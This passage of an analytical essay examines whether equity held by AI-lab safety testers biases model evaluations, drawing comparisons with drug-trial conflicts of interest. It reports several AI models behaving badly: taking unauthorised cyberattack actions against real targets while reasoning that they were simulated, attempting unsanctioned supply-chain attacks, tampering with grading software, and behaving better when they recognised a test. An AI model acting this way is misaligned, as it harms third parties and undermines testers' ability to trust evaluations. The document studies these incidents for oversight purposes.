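Staff at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, receive stock in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet earns much of its money from advertising, so the success of one model probably matters less to them than to someone at Anthropic or OpenAI. Dina reported that Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, which would also give them a small indirect stake in a competitor. All three companies appear to include equity in their safety testers' pay.

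Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Altman, who told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, signed a pledge the following year to give away most of his fortune. A founder who donates 80% of $20 billion still keeps $4 billion. The shares set aside for donation also create a conflict, because a founder who cares about her causes will want those shares to rise in value.

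### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. OpenAI could also punish former staff by excluding them from share sales, and private shares are worth little to someone who can't sell them.

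Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI's exit agreement put much more pressure on an individual than ordinary shares do. A former employee with ordinary shares could usually criticize the company without losing much money, because one person's criticism would barely change its value. Under the agreement, he could lose all the equity he had earned there.

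Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity and bore his signature. He may have signed them without reading that part, but the provision could keep people silent whether or not anyone enforced it. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and dropped that promise from its standard exit papers.

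In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, confirming that staff may go to regulators. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. A 2025 California law, SB 53, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks. It specifically protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but doesn't limit what shares they own.

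### How a test feeds into a release decision

Each of the three companies has published a safety framework that describes levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches those levels.

Staff test versions of the model during and after training. They have to try hard to get its best performance, with good instructions and enough computing time, because a half-hearted attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. They then judge whether the results reach a threshold and write up the evidence and proposed safeguards for an internal review. The companies revise these procedures often. The table lists the main arrangements in their 2025 frameworks.

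| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety staff and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Company leaders, whom a board committee can overrule |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Internal safety councils |

Most of these people work for the company and presumably own its shares. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake and help choose the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's listing documents as allowing the founders and employees, who have the most equity, to jointly overrule the trust.

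Test results often leave room for disagreement. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons. A company determined to avoid the expense could have concluded from the same evidence that the model had not reached it.

Judging what a model might do is harder than judging what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Misalignment means that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. The argument depends on both experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, and no formula turns that evidence into "very unlikely". The company lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.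 It also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Companies also have to decide when a new model is safe to use internally. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before its staff could use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent that carries out tasks on its own. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the company's tests, specialists ran about 12 assessments at once and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring.

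Rare behaviour is hard to find in 24 hours, and that is enough to explain this failure without considering shares. Anthropic also disclosed the failure, which a company intent on hiding bad news would not have done.

The public learns about most of this work from the system card, the document in which a company reports its tests of a model at release. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview covers tests required by the company's safety framework, tests of hacking skill, a long alignment assessment and an assessment of the model's welfare. The company writes the card and chooses what to include. Some cards also report outsiders' findings, including unwelcome ones. Apollo Research, a British group that looks for deception by AI models, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic printed that advice in the system card and said it had largely fixed the problem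 in the final version.

### What outside testers see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, has tested several models before their release. In late 2024 it did so jointly with its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its list of publications, AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration and records further agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026.

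The institute sometimes gets more freedom than a customer would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes testing models with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off, which shows what a model can do when those filters don't block it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model, tested before its release, attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. Cooperating with OpenAI evidently did not stop the institute from publishing a result unfavourable to the company.

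Government testers' salaries don't depend on how well a model does. British civil servants must declare shares whose value their work could affect. In the United States, a criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, with an exception for up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies involved. An American tester could therefore own $15,000 of Anthropic stock and still evaluate Claude, but the exception wouldn't cover OpenAI stock while the company is private. Even with these rules, a government tester may hope to work later at one of the companies, where colleagues have become millionaires.

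METR, an American non-profit that measures how well models perform long tasks, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. The government rules on shareholdings don't apply to METR or Apollo, so each group's own policies determine which shares their staff may own.

The terms of access can matter more than who pays. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report on its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, a condition that applied to none of METR's other published reports. METR got much better terms from Anthropic in 2026, when it investigated incidents in which Claude had mistakenly been connected to the internet during tests. Anthropic agreed to let METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who could share confidential information. The initial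 agreement ran for eight weeks.

METR and a team of Anthropic employees both reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Both groups had access to evidence beyond what the report contained. They agreed with the company about the level of risk, though both doubted some of its arguments and evidence. If equity made the employees more lenient, it didn't change their overall verdict. But this was only one report, and both groups worked with the company through several rounds of revision, so their opinions may have influenced the final text they endorsed.

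### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Picking the highest score exaggerates quality even if every score is measured honestly. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually correct this error, but the company would already have announced the inflated score.

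LMArena, which runs the rankings, disputed some of the paper's figures and replied that private testing helps companies find the version people like best. That is a legitimate use, but it doesn't require the company to keep the other versions' scores secret. The researchers also had an interest, since several worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. Their main argument doesn't depend on trusting them, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

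A company can also get a better score by choosing the test conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the score. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so the ranking of the two models depends on which of Astra's scores is used.

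Nobody hid anything in this case, and the adapted setup may fairly measure what Astra can do with the right software around it. Independent verification confirms its 100% score, but comparing that with another model's standard score would still be unfair, like comparing a new drug at its ideal dose with a rival drug at an ordinary one.

### Rivals test each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and compared them with its own models.

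Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 was, overall, at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they gave few false answers but were less useful.

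Anthropic's verdict on o3 is the most informative result, because the company rated a competitor's model as highly as its own on tests it had designed. A tester mainly trying to protect the share price would probably have avoided that result. The tests may even have favoured Anthropic, since a company tends to fix the problems its own tests detect.

However, the exercise can't show how either company behaves when it tests alone. As competitors, the companies had a reason to look for faults, but they also had a reason to be polite, because both knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models. Nobody knows which reason was stronger.

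### Two assessments of the same incident

In July 2026, AI models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI found no real-world harm. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an assessment of why the model had behaved this way.

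In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulations for the institute. Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

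Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covered nine of the institute's 43 runs with Mythos 5 and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That is harsher than the language in AISI (2026), which called the episode a serious incident and described the model's part in it as a failure of alignment. Anthropic could easily have chosen a milder description, since the institute had reported that the model often reasoned as if its targets were simulated.

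AISI was not a neutral party either. It had deliberately left the internet connection on and the safeguards off, so blaming the model would have drawn attention away from its own mistakes. Blaming the setup would have suited Anthropic. Yet AISI acknowledged that its choices had contributed, and Anthropic condemned its model's behaviour.

Anthropic's candour is somewhat less impressive because it knew the institute's report would appear the same day, and a lenient account would have looked bad next to it. The incident had also been public since August. A better test of the company's judgement is what it reported before anyone else had found the problem. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. This may well have been an honest description of the results, since the company's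 tests could have missed behaviour that appeared under the institute's unusual conditions.

The two organisations also differed over whether newer Claude models attacked less often because of better training or because of awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI also found an improvement in newer Claude models, but these models more often mentioned that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

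Outside testers can raise such doubts before a release only if the company gives them the model. eWeek reported that Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of the institute's pre-release testing in September 2026. The company had paused some external cybersecurity evaluations while it tightened security after the incident. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that Anthropic's own staff had to judge the new model without the institute that had exposed the problem in the old one.

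## How far does the evidence on trial investigators apply to AI laboratory staff?

The medical evidence is a good reason to distrust a company's control over tests of its own AI models. It is a much weaker guide to whether owning shares distorts individual testers' findings, and no study appears to have compared what AI researchers report with what they own. At current valuations, the founders who decide on releases could lose far more money from an unwelcome finding than the staff who run the tests.

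### A drug company's own employees are the closest match

An AI evaluator, like an investigator with equity, makes money if the product succeeds and makes judgement calls while testing it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs, for example by tampering with the software that graded them. Someone has to read the record of what the model did and decide whether it really solved the task. The company also controls who can use an unreleased model and which results the public sees.

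Even so, Wilson, the Penn professor who owned part of Genovo, is a poor model for an AI evaluator. He worked for a university that could have stopped him, whereas an evaluator works for the company itself, alongside colleagues and managers who also own shares. Drug company employees who are listed as authors of their company's trials are a better comparison. The best evidence that stock ownership is associated with favourable results comes from the trials that Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado examined, and such employees were probably a large part of the shareholders in those trials.

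The odds ratio of 3.53 from the trial research can't simply be applied to AI. A trial usually has one main outcome, and it's clear which result the company wants. A system card can contain hundreds of results, and it isn't always clear which ones help the company. Drug companies also test their own products, but more outsiders take part than in AI testing.

| Step | Late-stage drug trial | Test of a frontier model before release |
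|---|---|---|
| Planning the test | The company, with an ethics board's approval | The company |
| Taking the measurements | Mostly doctors at outside hospitals | Company staff and software |
| Checking the full results | A regulator | Company reviewers, sometimes with outsiders |
| Allowing the sale | A regulator | Company leaders |

Shares might therefore matter more at an AI company, where fewer people without a stake see the work. But some features of AI could make shares matter less.

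### Dangerous abilities can attract customers

A serious side effect is almost always bad news for a drug's maker, whereas a finding that an AI model can break into well-defended computer networks could both hurt and help its developer. It may delay the release or require expensive safeguards, but it also shows customers and investors how capable the model is.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic is accused of hype when it warns about AI. An analysis from Fudan University describes the company's proposal for a conditional international pause as part of a broader strategy that includes its position in cybersecurity. This doesn't make the warnings insincere, since they could be true and also help the company's marketing.

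Misalignment is much harder to sell than hacking skill, because few customers want a model that deceives them. A tester who holds shares might therefore be tempted to overstate a model's hacking skill and understate its dishonesty. Only the second resembles the Infuse papers, which understated harms. A system card full of alarming abilities is therefore weak evidence that the testers were independent. Anthropic's decision to print Apollo Research's advice against a release is better evidence.

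### Did Anthropic's delay cost its shareholders anything?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. If delays raise the share price, staff with equity have no financial reason to avoid findings that cause delays.

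One morning's trading can't establish that. Investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The shares were also volatile. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that they fell about 10% on the day after the listing, when other technology stocks were also falling. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) covered the first four trading days. Swings of that size would hide a true effect of 1% in either direction.

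The delay is also less relevant to testers' honesty than it first appears. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that no safety or security incident caused it, so no evaluator had to report a bad result and no manager had to accept one. The delay does suggest that leaders with billions of dollars in shares will sometimes accept slower progress. Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These staff moves are harder to dismiss as publicity than an essay is.

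Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a short-term disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. Both statements can be true, but neither is evidence of how often findings went unreported.

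### What a 1% loss would cost each person

Suppose a delay lowers a company's value by 1%. Someone with $4 million in shares would lose $40,000, while a founder with 2% of a company worth $500 billion would lose $100 million.

Anthropic's listing price valued the company at about three times that. According to the estimate Cameron cited, roughly half of its employees had more than $10 million in shares, so the typical employee probably had around that much. *Anthropic's IPO* (Fore, 2026) put each founder's stake at about $19.9 billion.

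These holdings matter to a tester only if her report could change what the company does, so the table multiplies each person's loss by an invented probability that their judgement decides whether the company delays.

| Person | Shares | Loss if value falls 1% | Chance of deciding the outcome | Average cost of raising the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent recruit | $4 million | $40,000 | 1% | $400 |
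| Typical employee | $10 million | $100,000 | 5% | $5,000 |
| Early hire who leads a safety team | $100 million | $1 million | 20% | $200,000 |
| Founder who makes the decision | $19.9 billion | $199 million | 100% | $199 million |

The chances are guesses, but no plausible change to them would alter the order, because the founder has both the largest stake and the most influence. Even if founders count only the fifth of their shares that they haven't pledged to give away, the loss is about $40 million. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reported lower prices within a week of the listing, which would reduce the figures in all four rows proportionally.

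The pattern may differ at OpenAI. If Altman still owns no equity in the company, some of his subordinates have a larger direct financial stake in its share price than he does.

For the recruit, $400 is too little to explain much. But employees usually lose their unvested shares when they leave, which gives her another reason to keep quiet. If all $4 million is unvested and she thinks an unwelcome report carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $200,000, or 500 times the figure in the table. So equity probably influences junior staff mainly through the fear of dismissal, rather than through one report's effect on the share price.

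### Staff would suffer in a disaster too

People who test an AI model have a reason for caution that most trial investigators lack, because they too could die if the model helped someone start a pandemic. A drug company's founder, by contrast, rarely takes the drug in the trial.

How far staff members' fear for their own safety offsets their financial incentive depends on the risk they see. American regulators value a statistical life at roughly $13 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. The typical employee would lose $100,000 from a delay. If she valued her own life at $13 million, the release would have to add about 0.8 percentage points to her chance of dying before fear outweighed the money. If she valued it at $130 million, the release would still have to add about 0.08 points, or one chance in 1,300, which is a large risk for a single model. Most people also care about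 their families and strangers, so this arithmetic understates their caution. Even so, self-preservation alone won't cancel the financial incentive unless a tester thinks the danger is serious.

The employees most worried about risk may leave. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September and spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day of the listing. If the most worried people resign, those who remain will be more optimistic on average, and an internal team could underestimate risks even if none of its members owned shares.

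### A model can be run again

Outsiders can often test the same AI model again, whereas nobody can repeat a finished drug trial on the same patients in the same condition. A company that expects outsiders to retest its model has less to gain by inflating a score.

*Vibe Coding* gives an example from SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. The highest score that a company reported for its own model was 80.0%, while the best result in independent runs by the firm Scale was roughly 59% to 61%. The two figures come from different models and setups, so the gap of about 20 points could reflect better models, more helpful software or more computing time, and it doesn't measure exaggeration. Outsiders could settle the question by running the same model in both setups.

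Companies' reports seldom include such checks. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included a third-party evaluation, though outsiders may have published their own results elsewhere. Twenty-two copied at least some of the scores for competing models from other reports, which may have used different test conditions.

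Repeating a test also does little to check the most important judgements. Outsiders can rerun a programming benchmark after a model's release, but they can't repeat months of use inside the company. By then the company has also already decided to release the model, and if it can help build a weapon, finding out after release is much less useful than finding out before.

### Protecting staff, auditing companies or paying people differently

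*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, is the best-known complaint from inside the industry. It dealt more with the threat to employees' equity than with the equity itself. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were from OpenAI by TIME's count. The signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The letter argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures wouldn't be enough to change this.

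The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop punishing critics by interfering with any "vested economic benefit". That wording would not clearly protect the unvested shares that a dismissed employee loses. The signatories also wanted anonymous ways to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They did not ask anyone to give up shares. All four signatories who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they thought speaking openly would harm them.

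Others want outsiders to do more of the judging. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that AI companies should not police themselves, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei accepts much of this. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some.

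The main argument for staff equity is that it keeps safety-minded experts at AI companies. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado note that companies commonly use stock to attract and keep employees. If an AI company gave shares to its engineers but paid its safety testers only modest salaries, some of the best testers would probably move to building models or to another company. Few people know how to test the newest models, whereas many doctors are qualified to run a trial, so patients lose little when one declines.

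This is a good argument for paying testers well, but not for paying them in their employer's shares. Cash, or shares in a broad fund, could keep them just as effectively. Anthropic itself seems somewhat uneasy about the lure of its stock, since Fore reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks job candidates what they would do if the shares fell to zero.

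Changing how testers are paid would not remove any bias that comes from their beliefs. Amodei's case for Anthropic is that a careful company at the frontier can pull its competitors towards safer practices, and he thinks this works better if that company is in the lead. An employee who agrees has an unselfish reason to want the next model released on time, and could misread an ambiguous result even without holding equity in the company.

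Staff with equity sometimes support limits on their industry. The AI Daily Brief lists coverage of a 2026 petition in which more than 1,100 AI workers asked the American government to help pace AI development. However, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, so signing it took much less courage than reporting a fault in an employer's model.

### What researchers have counted so far

The nearest existing research records AI authors' employers but not their shareholdings. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on natural language processing. At least one author had an industry affiliation in 27.65% of them, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg didn't examine whether these papers reached different conclusions, but they suggested comparing researchers' work before and after joining a company.

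They also pointed out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. That makes a study like Ahn's difficult, because there are few declarations to start from. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article on AI policy had for-profit affiliations that the article did not disclose. The five included co-founders of several AI companies, who presumably owned large stakes.

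Researchers could start by comparing companies' scores with outsiders' scores for the same model on the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a useful format that labels each score as produced by the developer, a third party or both together. Averaging the differences over many models would show whether companies report higher scores. Like the comparisons of company-funded drug trials, though, this comparison would measure the company's influence and not the effect of any employee's shares.

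### An experiment on evaluators' shares

Researchers could isolate the effect of equity in AI in a way they can't in medicine, because hundreds of people can judge the same evidence. They could collect transcripts in which models from several companies behave questionably, and ask evaluators, including employees with different amounts of equity and outsiders with none, to rate the severity of each from 1 to 10. Each evaluator would see which company made the model for a different random subset of the transcripts.

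The ratings below are invented. Both groups rate transcripts from the employees' own company.

| Raters | Company hidden | Company named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees with shares | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| Outsiders | 6.1 | 6.0 | −0.1 |

Learning the company's name made employees 0.5 points more lenient than it made outsiders. Better models can't explain this, since everyone rated the same behaviour. But loyalty could explain it as well as money, so the study would also need to test whether leniency grows with the size of the stake:

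*rating = usual severity of the transcript + usual strictness of the rater + L × (own company named) + E × (own company named) × (size of stake) + other effects of naming the company + chance*

L is the leniency that employees would show even with a negligible stake. E, the number of interest, is the extra leniency that comes with a larger stake.

Early employees have the largest stakes and may also be the most loyal, which would distort E. Comparing people who joined shortly before and shortly after a jump in the company's value would help, because the difference in their stakes would come mostly from timing rather than character. OpenAI's August share sale valued it at $852 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gave $1.25 trillion as OpenAI's latest target valuation. Ignoring the effect of newly issued shares, a recruit who received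 $1 million of equity at the August price would have about $1.47 million at the higher one, while someone who received $1 million for the same job at the new price would still have $1 million.

Detecting an overall effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 3,100 ratings, or 31 each from 100 people, if the ratings were independent. Measuring E would take more, but gathering the ratings would still be far easier than recording the 11,000 heart attacks that a comparable study of drug trials would need.

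Raters might recognise a model from its style, so the researchers should ask them to guess which model they are rating and check whether the results depend on correct guesses. They should also publish their analysis plan in advance and keep individual holdings confidential. People may be more careful when they know they are in a study, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The experiment couldn't test Anthropic's seven founders statistically, or show how a company chooses which tests to run and publish.

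### Which medical safeguards would work for AI?

Separate outcome assessors would carry over most easily. A company could send transcripts from its own models and its competitors' to people without shares, who would rate them without knowing which model produced each one. This would reduce bias in individual ratings, whether it came from money, loyalty or ambition. The testers who know a model best could still design the tests and explain odd results.

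Giving outsiders the raw data should also work. AI is better suited to this in one respect, because a transcript preserves everything a model wrote, while a patient's chart contains only what a doctor recorded. But some transcripts contain customers' private information or instructions for making weapons, so outsiders would have to read them under security rules, perhaps as embedded evaluators. They would also need to choose the transcripts themselves, because a company could leave out the worst ones.

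Registration would suit planned tests. Before testing, a company would record which versions of the model it will test, how it will score them and what result would trigger stronger safeguards. People would then notice if it tried 27 versions and announced only the best score. Open-ended searches for bad behaviour are harder to register because nobody knows beforehand what they will find, but a company could at least record that a search took place and how long it lasted. Medical journals could insist on registration, but AI companies publish their own system cards, so a government or large customers would have to insist on it instead.

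Testers can sell their shares, but only slowly. Fore reported that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell 10% of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. A tester who sold as much as possible would still hold more than half her shares for some time. Paying new testers in cash would avoid the problem, and companies could let current testers exchange their shares for a broad fund.

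The medical colleges presume that anyone with a significant stake should stay out of the research. That presumption would work poorly at a frontier AI company, because it would exclude almost everyone who understands the model. Disclosing each employee's holdings would not help much either, because readers can already assume that most of the staff own shares.

None of this deals with the founders' conflict, which they could remove only by giving up much of their ownership. The alternative is to give someone without shares the power to stop a release. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust formally has that power, but also cites a former employee who doubted that the trust has any meaningful power. The founders and employees may also be able to overrule it. A regulator that had to approve each release would not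 need their consent to stop one.
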